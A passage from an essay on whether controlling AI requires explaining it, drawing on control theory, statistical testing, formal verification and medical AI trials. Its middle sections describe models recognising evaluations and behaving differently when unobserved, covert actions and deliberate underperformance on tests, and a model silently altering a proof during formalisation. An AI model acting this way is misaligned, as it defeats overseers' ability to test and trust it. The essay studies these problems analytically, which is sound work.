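| 3 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1 | 10 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 577 |

At k = 5 the bather overcorrects by more each time, so the temperature swings grow. A negative k, as with a tap fitted backwards, also makes the error grow.

So the bather needs to know which way the tap works and roughly how strong its effect could be, but not the exact value of k or the plumbing that produces it. If they suspect that k could be as high as 15, they can correct by a tenth of the gap instead of half, which works for any k below 20. But the smaller correction can be slower. At k = 1, it leaves an error of 3.5 after ten steps, compared with 0.01 for the larger one.

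Feedback can even work better than exact but outdated knowledge. Someone who had measured k = 1 precisely would set the tap to 10 and stop checking. If k then changed to 3, the water would go to 30 and stay there. The bather who kept reading and adjusting would be back within 0.1 of the target in eight steps.

This is a fairly clean counterexample to the premise that control requires an explanation, though it still involves a loose prediction that the error will shrink. For AI systems, the hard part is setting a bound on how strongly the system might respond. A plumber can say that no tap is fifty times as strong as another, but it is much less clear who could say how strongly an AI agent might react to a change in its instructions.

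### The good regulator theorem

Many people believe that *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves that every controller needs a model. The paper is about cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby claimed that making a model "is thus necessary" and suggested that the living brain must work this way too.

In their set-up, a system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

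H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem concerns the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy. Such a regulator follows a fixed rule h, which assigns one response to each state of the system.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes responds one way and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would make the distribution more lopsided, which lowers the entropy. A regulator that already minimizes entropy can't be improved, so in any given state all its responses must lead to the same outcome. It can then keep one response in each state and drop the rest, which leaves a fixed rule.

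Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because the regulator's actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". This is a weak sense of the word, since "heat when cold, cool when hot" counts as a model but contains nothing about how fast a room warms. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule may give the same response in every state, as it could if sealing the room kept it at the same temperature in all weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, because a room that stays at the same freezing temperature every day has zero entropy.

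Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that the theorem leaves out some regulators that do just as well without being models, which they call "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that this might be "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". But the title is still influential. *From Maps to Metabolism*, a November 2026 paper on machine consciousness, fully accepts that internal models are needed and says that a thermostat contains one.

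Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace the theorem with one that does cover every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable conditions that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them consistently, and believing that its goal is met. The observer supplies this interpretation, and it can be trivial. For example, an observer can credit a doorstop with the unchanging belief that its goal is met.

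Their definition of good regulation is easy to satisfy. Even the software company above would meet it, because x2 stays at zero if it starts at exactly zero. So if someone has kept an AI system within bounds so far, we may be able to describe them as having a model of it, but that description could be as uninformative as it is for the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues don't think their own theorem supports Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators begin by building a model.

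### A model of the target

Control engineers have a more careful result, the internal model principle. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) found that a controller needs feedback of the quantity it regulates to keep its output on target even when the system's parameters shift a little. It also needs a model of the outside signals, meaning the target it has to follow and the disturbances it has to cancel.

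The shower rule contains such a model, in the part that reads "u(t) +". When the error is zero, the rule repeats its last setting, so it generates a constant, which fully describes a target that stays put. Engineers call this part an integrator, and *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives it as the familiar example. Without it, the bather would set the tap to half the current gap each time, and at k = 1 the water would settle at 3.3 instead of 10. Because the original rule models only a constant target, it would trail two degrees behind forever if the target rose by one degree per step.

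None of this is knowledge of how the system works inside. By analogy, a lender that wants to hold its default rate steady through a recession would need a good idea of how recessions unfold, but could know much less about the network that scores its applicants. The analogy is loose because Francis and Wonham proved their result for linear systems and small changes. Wonham's later version also covers nonlinear systems, but he says that it still represents only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves questions of learning and adaptation open.

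Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both results rely on a definition of "internal model" so permissive that systems without one also qualify. He would reserve the term for something that makes predictions about the system it models, in a form the agent can use to guide its actions.

### What a general agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a theorem that comes much closer to this stricter sense. Their environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some fixed probability P. The agent receives goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the greatest number of sub-goals it can handle. On every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. It then follows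 that anyone can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method estimates P, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, from the agent's bets, without reading its weights. A tester asks the agent to go to state s and take action a 100 times, and to commit at the start to seeing s′ either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. It picks "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high, so if it switches near k = 30, P is about 0.3.

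For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same agent, the error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent may never have had to learn some unlikely transitions, which are the ones that matter most to anyone worried about a single catastrophic error.

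They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This theorem can be applied to the control of AI in two ways, depending on who counts as the agent. If the AI is the agent, people can work out the model of the world it has learned without examining its internals, and Richens and colleagues hope to use such models to check whether its plans are safe. But the model describes the AI's surroundings, so it might show that the AI knows what happens when it deletes a company's records without showing whether it will delete them. The theorem also doesn't show that the AI uses the model to plan.

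If a human supervisor is the agent, the AI system is the environment. A supervisor who could steer the system to almost any multi-step goal would have to know, at least implicitly, how likely it is to respond in different ways. This supports the half of Yampolskiy's premise about prediction, but not the half about explanation, because the probabilities describe which responses tend to follow the supervisor's actions, not why they do.

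Most supervisors want less than that. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model. To choose between two buttons, a person has to know which is more likely to work in the next moment, but not how likely either is to work. Someone who only wants the system off a moment from now is in roughly that position.

A supervisor who has to keep control in changing conditions needs to know more. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what would change if something else did. Such a model is close to an explanation, so the result is probably the best formal support for the view that control requires one. The lender, for example, would need to know that a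 wave of layoffs will distort its score because the score depends on time in the current job, but it would not need to know which weights create that dependence.

All of these theorems also depend on who sets the goals and in what terms. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. He notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, and that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly and know nothing of the world behind the observations. Similarly, the manager who watches only the failing tests is an excellent controller when judged by the gauge, and needs no knowledge of x2.

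### Where an AI system differs from a shower

Reading a thermometer doesn't change the water's temperature, but some AI models can recognise when people are testing them and may then behave differently. Suppose that k is 1 when someone reads the gauge and 5 otherwise. The bather's rule settles on a tap setting of 10, so every reading is the desired 10, but the water is at 50 the rest of the time. More readings of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

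An engineer could add "someone is reading the gauge" to the list of numbers that make up the state. But then a reading could show how the system behaves when no one is reading only if the system couldn't recognise that it was being read. The bets that Richens and colleagues use have the same weakness, because they depend on the agent trying to achieve the goal it was given. If an agent chose badly on purpose whenever it recognised the question, it would no longer meet the theorem's conditions, and the model recovered from its choices could be wrong. In such cases, an independent look at the internal workings might provide information that no amount of steering would.

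The other difference is that feedback acts on errors that have already happened. Conant and Ashby thought it "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" for this reason. In their example, a cow's brain raises heat production only after its blood has cooled. Ordinarily, nerves in the skin detect cold air and the body reacts before the blood temperature falls at all.

In the shower with k = 3, the bather's first correction takes the water from 0 to 15 before it settles at 10. If anything above 12 scalds, the bather is burned before the water settles. Richens and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is final, and that the probabilities never change. But an AI agent that has published a customer's medical records can't return to the state in which they were private, and a company that retrains its model changes the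 probabilities.

A controller who must not overshoot needs to know more in advance. The factor 1 − 0.5k must never be negative, so k can be at most 2, rather than anything below 4. Someone who knows only that k is below 4 has to correct by a quarter of the gap instead of half. The controller still needs only a bound, not an explanation, but needs it before the first step. The bather can find it easily by opening the tap slightly and feeling the water, because the shower responds in proportion at every setting. A small test like this may not work for an AI agent, because one that behaves well with a budget of ten dollars may not behave the same way with ten million.

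## Checking the results: what good outcomes show

Most people first check whether an AI system's results have been good. This check requires no access to the system's internal workings, and for many systems it is the most informative one available. How much it shows depends on how people collected the results and on what cases the system will handle later.

### Three thousand clean tests

A careful tester decides what counts as correct before seeing any outputs, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards for accepting an odd one. The tester then draws cases at random from the conditions in which people will use the system, runs them and counts the failures. Finally, the tester works out how high the system's failure rate could be, given that count.

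Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of all cases, and each test is an independent draw. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, testers look for the p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

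p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance that n tests would all pass would be less than one in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 errors a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day.

| Clean tests | Failure rate they still allow | Errors a day at a million decisions a day |
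|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If an engineer fixes each failure and reruns the same cases until they all pass, the final run is very weak evidence about the failure rate, because those cases are no longer a random sample.

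The bound also does not show how errors are distributed among people. Suppose one loan applicant in a thousand is a recent immigrant, and the lender's network gets every one of their cases wrong and all others right. Its failure rate is 0.1%, and there is a 5% chance that 3,000 random tests will include no recent immigrants. A bound of 0.1% is therefore compatible both with rare errors spread across all applicants and with an error in every recent immigrant's case. To rule out the second, the tester has to sample recent immigrants separately.

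### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this kind of testing would take for software that people's lives depend on. A typical requirement was a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met it would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

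The rule of three applies to time as well as to test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster will happen less than once a century, testers would have to run the system for three centuries without one, or run 300 copies for a year without one in conditions as varied as those of the three centuries. So even if a system were safe enough, no feasible amount of testing would show it, which supports Yampolskiy's worry about rare catastrophes better than his own arithmetic did.

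Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.08% over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures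 were independent.

Companies that use one AI model to check another's work rely on the same assumption. Suppose one model makes a mistake in one of every hundred pieces of code, and a second model misses one mistake in a hundred. If their errors are independent, one piece in 10,000 gets through with a mistake. If the models learned from similar data and have the same blind spots, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred, and only testing the two together would show what it is.

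Testing can still establish a very low bound on the failure rate when a system decides rarely but runs fast in a test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. This case matters more now than it did in 1993 because AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, so machine time is often not the obstacle. But somebody has to judge every output, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the program.

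*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Those levels may be enough for a system that scores loan applications.

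### When the conditions change

Even when a test is sound, its bound holds only for the mix of cases tested. If the lender opens branches in a city where recent immigrants make up 5% of applicants, the error rate of the network above will rise from 0.1% to 5% there, even though its weights haven't changed.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Defense Department, defines assurance narrowly, as grounds for sufficient confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". Because testers can't cover every foreseeable condition and AI systems often fail in unexpected ways, the framework makes any approval depend on continued monitoring and retesting.

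This is good practice, but the scope has to list the conditions that matter, because nobody can retest after a change they didn't know was relevant. A lender would probably notice a recession, but might not notice that a payroll company had started reporting job start dates in a different format.

### Right for the wrong reason

In the standard example of this, researchers in the 1990s trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A neural network predicted best. But another model consisted of rules that people could read, and one was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

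*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains why the model learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was therefore true of the records. Any test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, and a model that followed it would have scored better than one that didn't. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that made the rule true. The researchers decided against using the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could identify by reading the network.

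A doctor could have caught the asthma error without looking inside the network, by entering the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without. But the doctor would have to think of testing for asthma first. People who read a model's rules can find errors they would never have thought to test for, and this seems to me a stronger argument for readable models than the asthma error alone.

 

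### When the system recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that the system treats a test like any other case. A loan scorer does, since it receives the same row of numbers either way. A general-purpose language model may not, because tests often have recognizable signs, such as an odd company name, a temptation that is too convenient, and stakes that appear in the first paragraph.

Researchers can measure this evaluation awareness by asking models directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have told them apart about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

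A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Researchers check by searching the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. It reports that over one stretch of training, the share of test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The real share may have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

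The study mainly aimed to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. The training seemed to work very well, cutting the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, while its absence increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models noticing the test.

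Suppose a model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it detects one. Of 3,000 clean tests, only 300 are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so the earlier bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model detects every test, no number of clean tests gives a bound.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise, for example by building them from real past tasks. They can also intervene inside the model, as Anthropic did in an experiment described in its September 2025 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model had written that it suspected it was being tested. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that distinguish test-like text from ordinary text, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. In some versions of the experiment, the model then misbehaved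 more often.

Anthropic did similar work on Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026. Apollo Research had early access to the model but gave no formal assessment of it. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

When a model recognises tests, black-box testing can't show what it would do with exactly the same input if it didn't take it for a test. These interventions address that question. This is a real argument for looking inside, though a narrower one than Yampolskiy's, because the researchers have to know which pattern goes with recognising a test but not how the model reaches its decisions.

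Suppressing part of a model's activity may damage the model and so cause misbehaviour, so researchers should also suppress unrelated patterns equally strongly and see whether the model misbehaves then too. If they have found only some of the patterns involved, the model may still recognise the test, in which case they have no reason to be reassured by its good behaviour.

### Outputs that carry their own check

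Some results can be checked without trusting the system that produced them. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. The check works however the program found the numbers, and whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

Mathematical proofs can be checked in the same way. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check whether each step follows from the ones before. The checking program is far simpler than an AI model that writes proofs, and it applies the same rules whoever the author is.

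On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs, but not all, came with a version in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without one could contain errors.

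OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that no computer had checked.

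Mathematicians have to read those themselves. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even a successful check covers less than it may seem to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem is that

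p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model quietly found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, and the proof on paper was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result, its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and so establishes less. They say the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have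 produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

With a machine-checked proof, nobody needs to understand the model or even follow the proof, but somebody still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the theorem people wanted. That is usually much less work than checking the proof. Few other decisions come with anything like such a proof. The lender's network, for example, can't prove that an applicant it refused would have defaulted.

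### Proving something about the network itself

Where single outputs carry no check, engineers can sometimes prove that a network will never produce a certain kind of output. This is formal verification. A very small network shows how it works:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Each "max" is a unit common in neural networks that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by considering three cases. If x is below 0, both units give zero and y = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives zero and y = x. If x is above 1, both units give positive numbers and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do, and it doesn't require knowing what the network is for.

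The best-known early application was ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that can be active or inactive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The program splits a case in two only when it can't otherwise determine whether the property holds.

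For most of the networks, the verifier proved that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". For some other properties, it found inputs that violated them, which engineers can then examine.

Newer tools can verify image-recognition networks with millions of weights, but mostly for narrow properties, such as that a slight change in the pixels won't change the label. Today's language models are thousands of times larger. The main difficulty, though, may be stating the property to prove, because it has to be expressed in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. This is possible for "never advises 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is approaching", but nobody knows how to do it for "never deceives the user".

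Engineers can instead plan for the proof from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. A company might put a small, simple program between an AI agent and its bank account, and prove that no payment above a limit gets through, whatever the agent does. The company would learn nothing about the agent from this proof.

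### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite this theorem to argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle.

Suppose an engineer had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it will ever delete a file. The engineer could take any program, disable its deletions, and add a line at the end that deletes a file. The altered program would delete a file only if the original finishes, so the engineer could use the checker to find out whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, a result known as the halting problem.

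The theorem applies to a single method that has to work on every program, so it's still possible to prove something about a particular one. For example, a program that consists of the line "print 7" clearly never deletes a file. A checker may also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "don't know", as many practical tools do.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a network of fixed size. A network that reads five 32-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer could in principle try them all, but it would take too long. The theorem comes closer to applying to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs with as much memory as it needs. The agent's developers can't count on a checker that works for every program, but they can restrict the agent to running programs that a checker can handle.

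Bastounis and colleagues prove a comparable result, that translating mathematical texts faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This result also doesn't rule out success in particular cases. The researchers compared one paper with one piece of Lean code and found where the two disagree.

### The case that reliability is enough

Several philosophers think demanding explanations gets the priorities wrong, and they often use examples from medicine. Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone found its mechanism. Their justification was evidence that it helped, and London thinks accuracy, shown in careful tests, should likewise count for more than explanation in medical AI.

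Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress their irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The explanation was clear and each step seemed right, but when researchers ran a randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that reliability should replace explanation as the basis for trusting an algorithm. People are justified in trusting its results if it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks, tests of whether the results hold under changed assumptions, the method's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that reliability alone doesn't entitle a doctor to act on a result, because the patient's values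 matter too.

Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a black-box problem. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her argument that people want interpretability as a means to other things, such as fairness or reliability, and that there may be better ways to get them. She also argues that the causes of an output are not its justification.

This is right about justification, but knowing the causes still helps predict failures. Knowing what produced the pneumonia rule didn't justify it, but doctors could use that knowledge to predict exactly when the rule would fail.

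The best evidence for the reliability view is the MASAI trial, which tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*).

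*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January. The main measure was interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a demanding standard of correctness. Unlike a lender, which doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a screening programme that waits long enough finds out about many of the cancers it missed.

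The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish the 12% reduction that some headlines reported. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates come to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about √(82 + 93), or 13, and the observed difference is 11. The trial did show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a set margin, which is what it was designed to test.

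Other results favoured the AI more clearly. Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers than standard reading, which found 73.8%, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to epocrates. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that earlier analyses had shown 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work for radiologists. More detection is not always better, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Researchers could measure all of these results without explaining how the network scores a scan.

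MASAI also avoids two of the problems above. The test was real screening, so there was no difference between test and use for the system to detect. And the researchers tested the whole procedure, including what radiologists did with the scores, so an error like the asthma rule could have shown up as missed cancers.

The usual reply is that a trial covers only the conditions it was run in. MASAI tested one commercial system in one national programme, on women aged 40 to 74, with at least one radiologist reading every scan. Its results are not evidence about clinics where no radiologist reads the scans, and they are weaker evidence about other countries, other products or the next version of the same software.

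London's side can answer that drugs have the same problem, and that doctors deal with it by running further trials and watching for side effects. This works when failures are small and show up in time. A missed cancer is terrible for one woman, but the programme can count such cases and change course. Randomised trials can't be used for a failure that must not happen even once, because they can only measure failures that are allowed to happen.

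Further trials are also slow, and software changes quickly. If a hospital buys a new scanner, somebody has to decide whether the Swedish results still apply. They can wait at least two years for another count of interval cancers, or try to find out what the network responds to in a scan and whether the new scanner changes that.

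## Testing whether the system can be predicted

The hospital with the new scanner has to decide whether to use the software on scans that nobody has taken yet. The Swedish trial tested the software on other machines, so switching it on amounts to predicting how it will perform on this one. People can test predictions too, if they write them down before the system runs. Yampolskiy says a controller needs both explanation and prediction. Control theory gave more support to prediction, but it did not settle exactly what a controller has to predict.

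### Four things to forecast

A lender's staff could make several kinds of forecast about its network:

- how often it will be right overall
- whether it will be right about one particular borrower
- its exact output, such as a score of 0.18 for one application
- how it will behave in a kind of situation it hasn't met, such as the first recession since its training

Skill at one of these kinds of prediction doesn't carry over to the others. The lender can predict the network's exact output by running a copy on the same application the evening before. The copy will output 0.18, but the lender will have learned nothing new about whether the borrower will repay.

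Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field of that name. Their example is a classifier that gives everything the same label. If it labels every photograph "husky", anyone can read the program, explain it and predict its next output with certainty. But to predict where it will be wrong, they need to know which photographs show wolves, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve. Someone can therefore understand a mechanism completely and still be unable to predict its mistakes.

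### Scoring a forecaster

The tester first decides how to mark the outputs and picks cases that the forecaster hasn't seen. For each case, the forecaster writes down the probability that the system will get it right. The system runs only after these forecasts are recorded, because people who already know a result tend to remember having expected it.

The Brier score is a common way to compare forecasts with results. If f is the forecast probability that the system is right and o is the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), the score is the average of (f − o)² over all cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

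Suppose a system handles 100 cases and fails on ten. Anna gives every case a 0.9 probability of success. Ben gives ten cases a probability of 0.3, and the system fails on eight of them. He gives the other ninety a probability of 0.97, and the system fails on two.

| Forecast | From right answers | From wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 0.9 for all 100 | 90 × 0.01 = 0.90 | 10 × 0.81 = 8.10 | 9.00 |
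| Ben, 0.3 for ten | 2 × 0.49 = 0.98 | 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 | 1.70 |
| Ben, 0.97 for ninety | 88 × 0.0009 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.9409 = 1.88 | 1.96 |

Dividing by 100 gives Anna 0.09 and Ben about 0.037. Anna knows the success rate exactly, while Ben knows roughly where the failures fall.

Anna couldn't have done better without telling the cases apart. If every case has the same probability p of success, a forecast of f has an expected score of

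p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is zero when she states the true probability, so she gains nothing by sounding surer than she is. She cannot change p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9.

If the staff have time to review ten cases, they can use Ben's forecasts to find eight of the ten failures. Anna's forecasts give them no reason to pick one case over another, so they would have to choose at random and would find one failure on average.

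### A proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence

Yampolskiy's claim that people can't predict a sufficiently advanced AI rests on a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. It works by contradiction, which means assuming the opposite of the conclusion and deriving something impossible:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
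3. Then that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Steps 2 and 3 equate accurate prediction with equal intelligence, but people can often predict accurately without it. If a grandmaster's king is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict the move. The beginner could also predict a chess program's moves by running an identical copy on a phone, at least if the program contains no randomness.

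Yampolskiy could reply that the beginner and the phone together are as good as the program. But his definition compares the machine with an unaided person. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that by a human he means one "with a paper and a pencil", without the internet or another AI to help. Someone who predicts a superintelligence with the help of another machine doesn't become as smart as it on this definition, so there is no contradiction. (Running a copy is more like a rehearsal than foresight, and it works only if the copy receives the same inputs. Still, someone who sees a decision before it takes effect can block it.)

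Even if every step of the proof is correct, it shows only that a person can't predict every decision. It doesn't show how many they will miss, so someone who correctly predicted 999 decisions in a thousand wouldn't contradict it. Yampolskiy carefully limits his claim to the impossibility of predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he allows that people can do better than chance.

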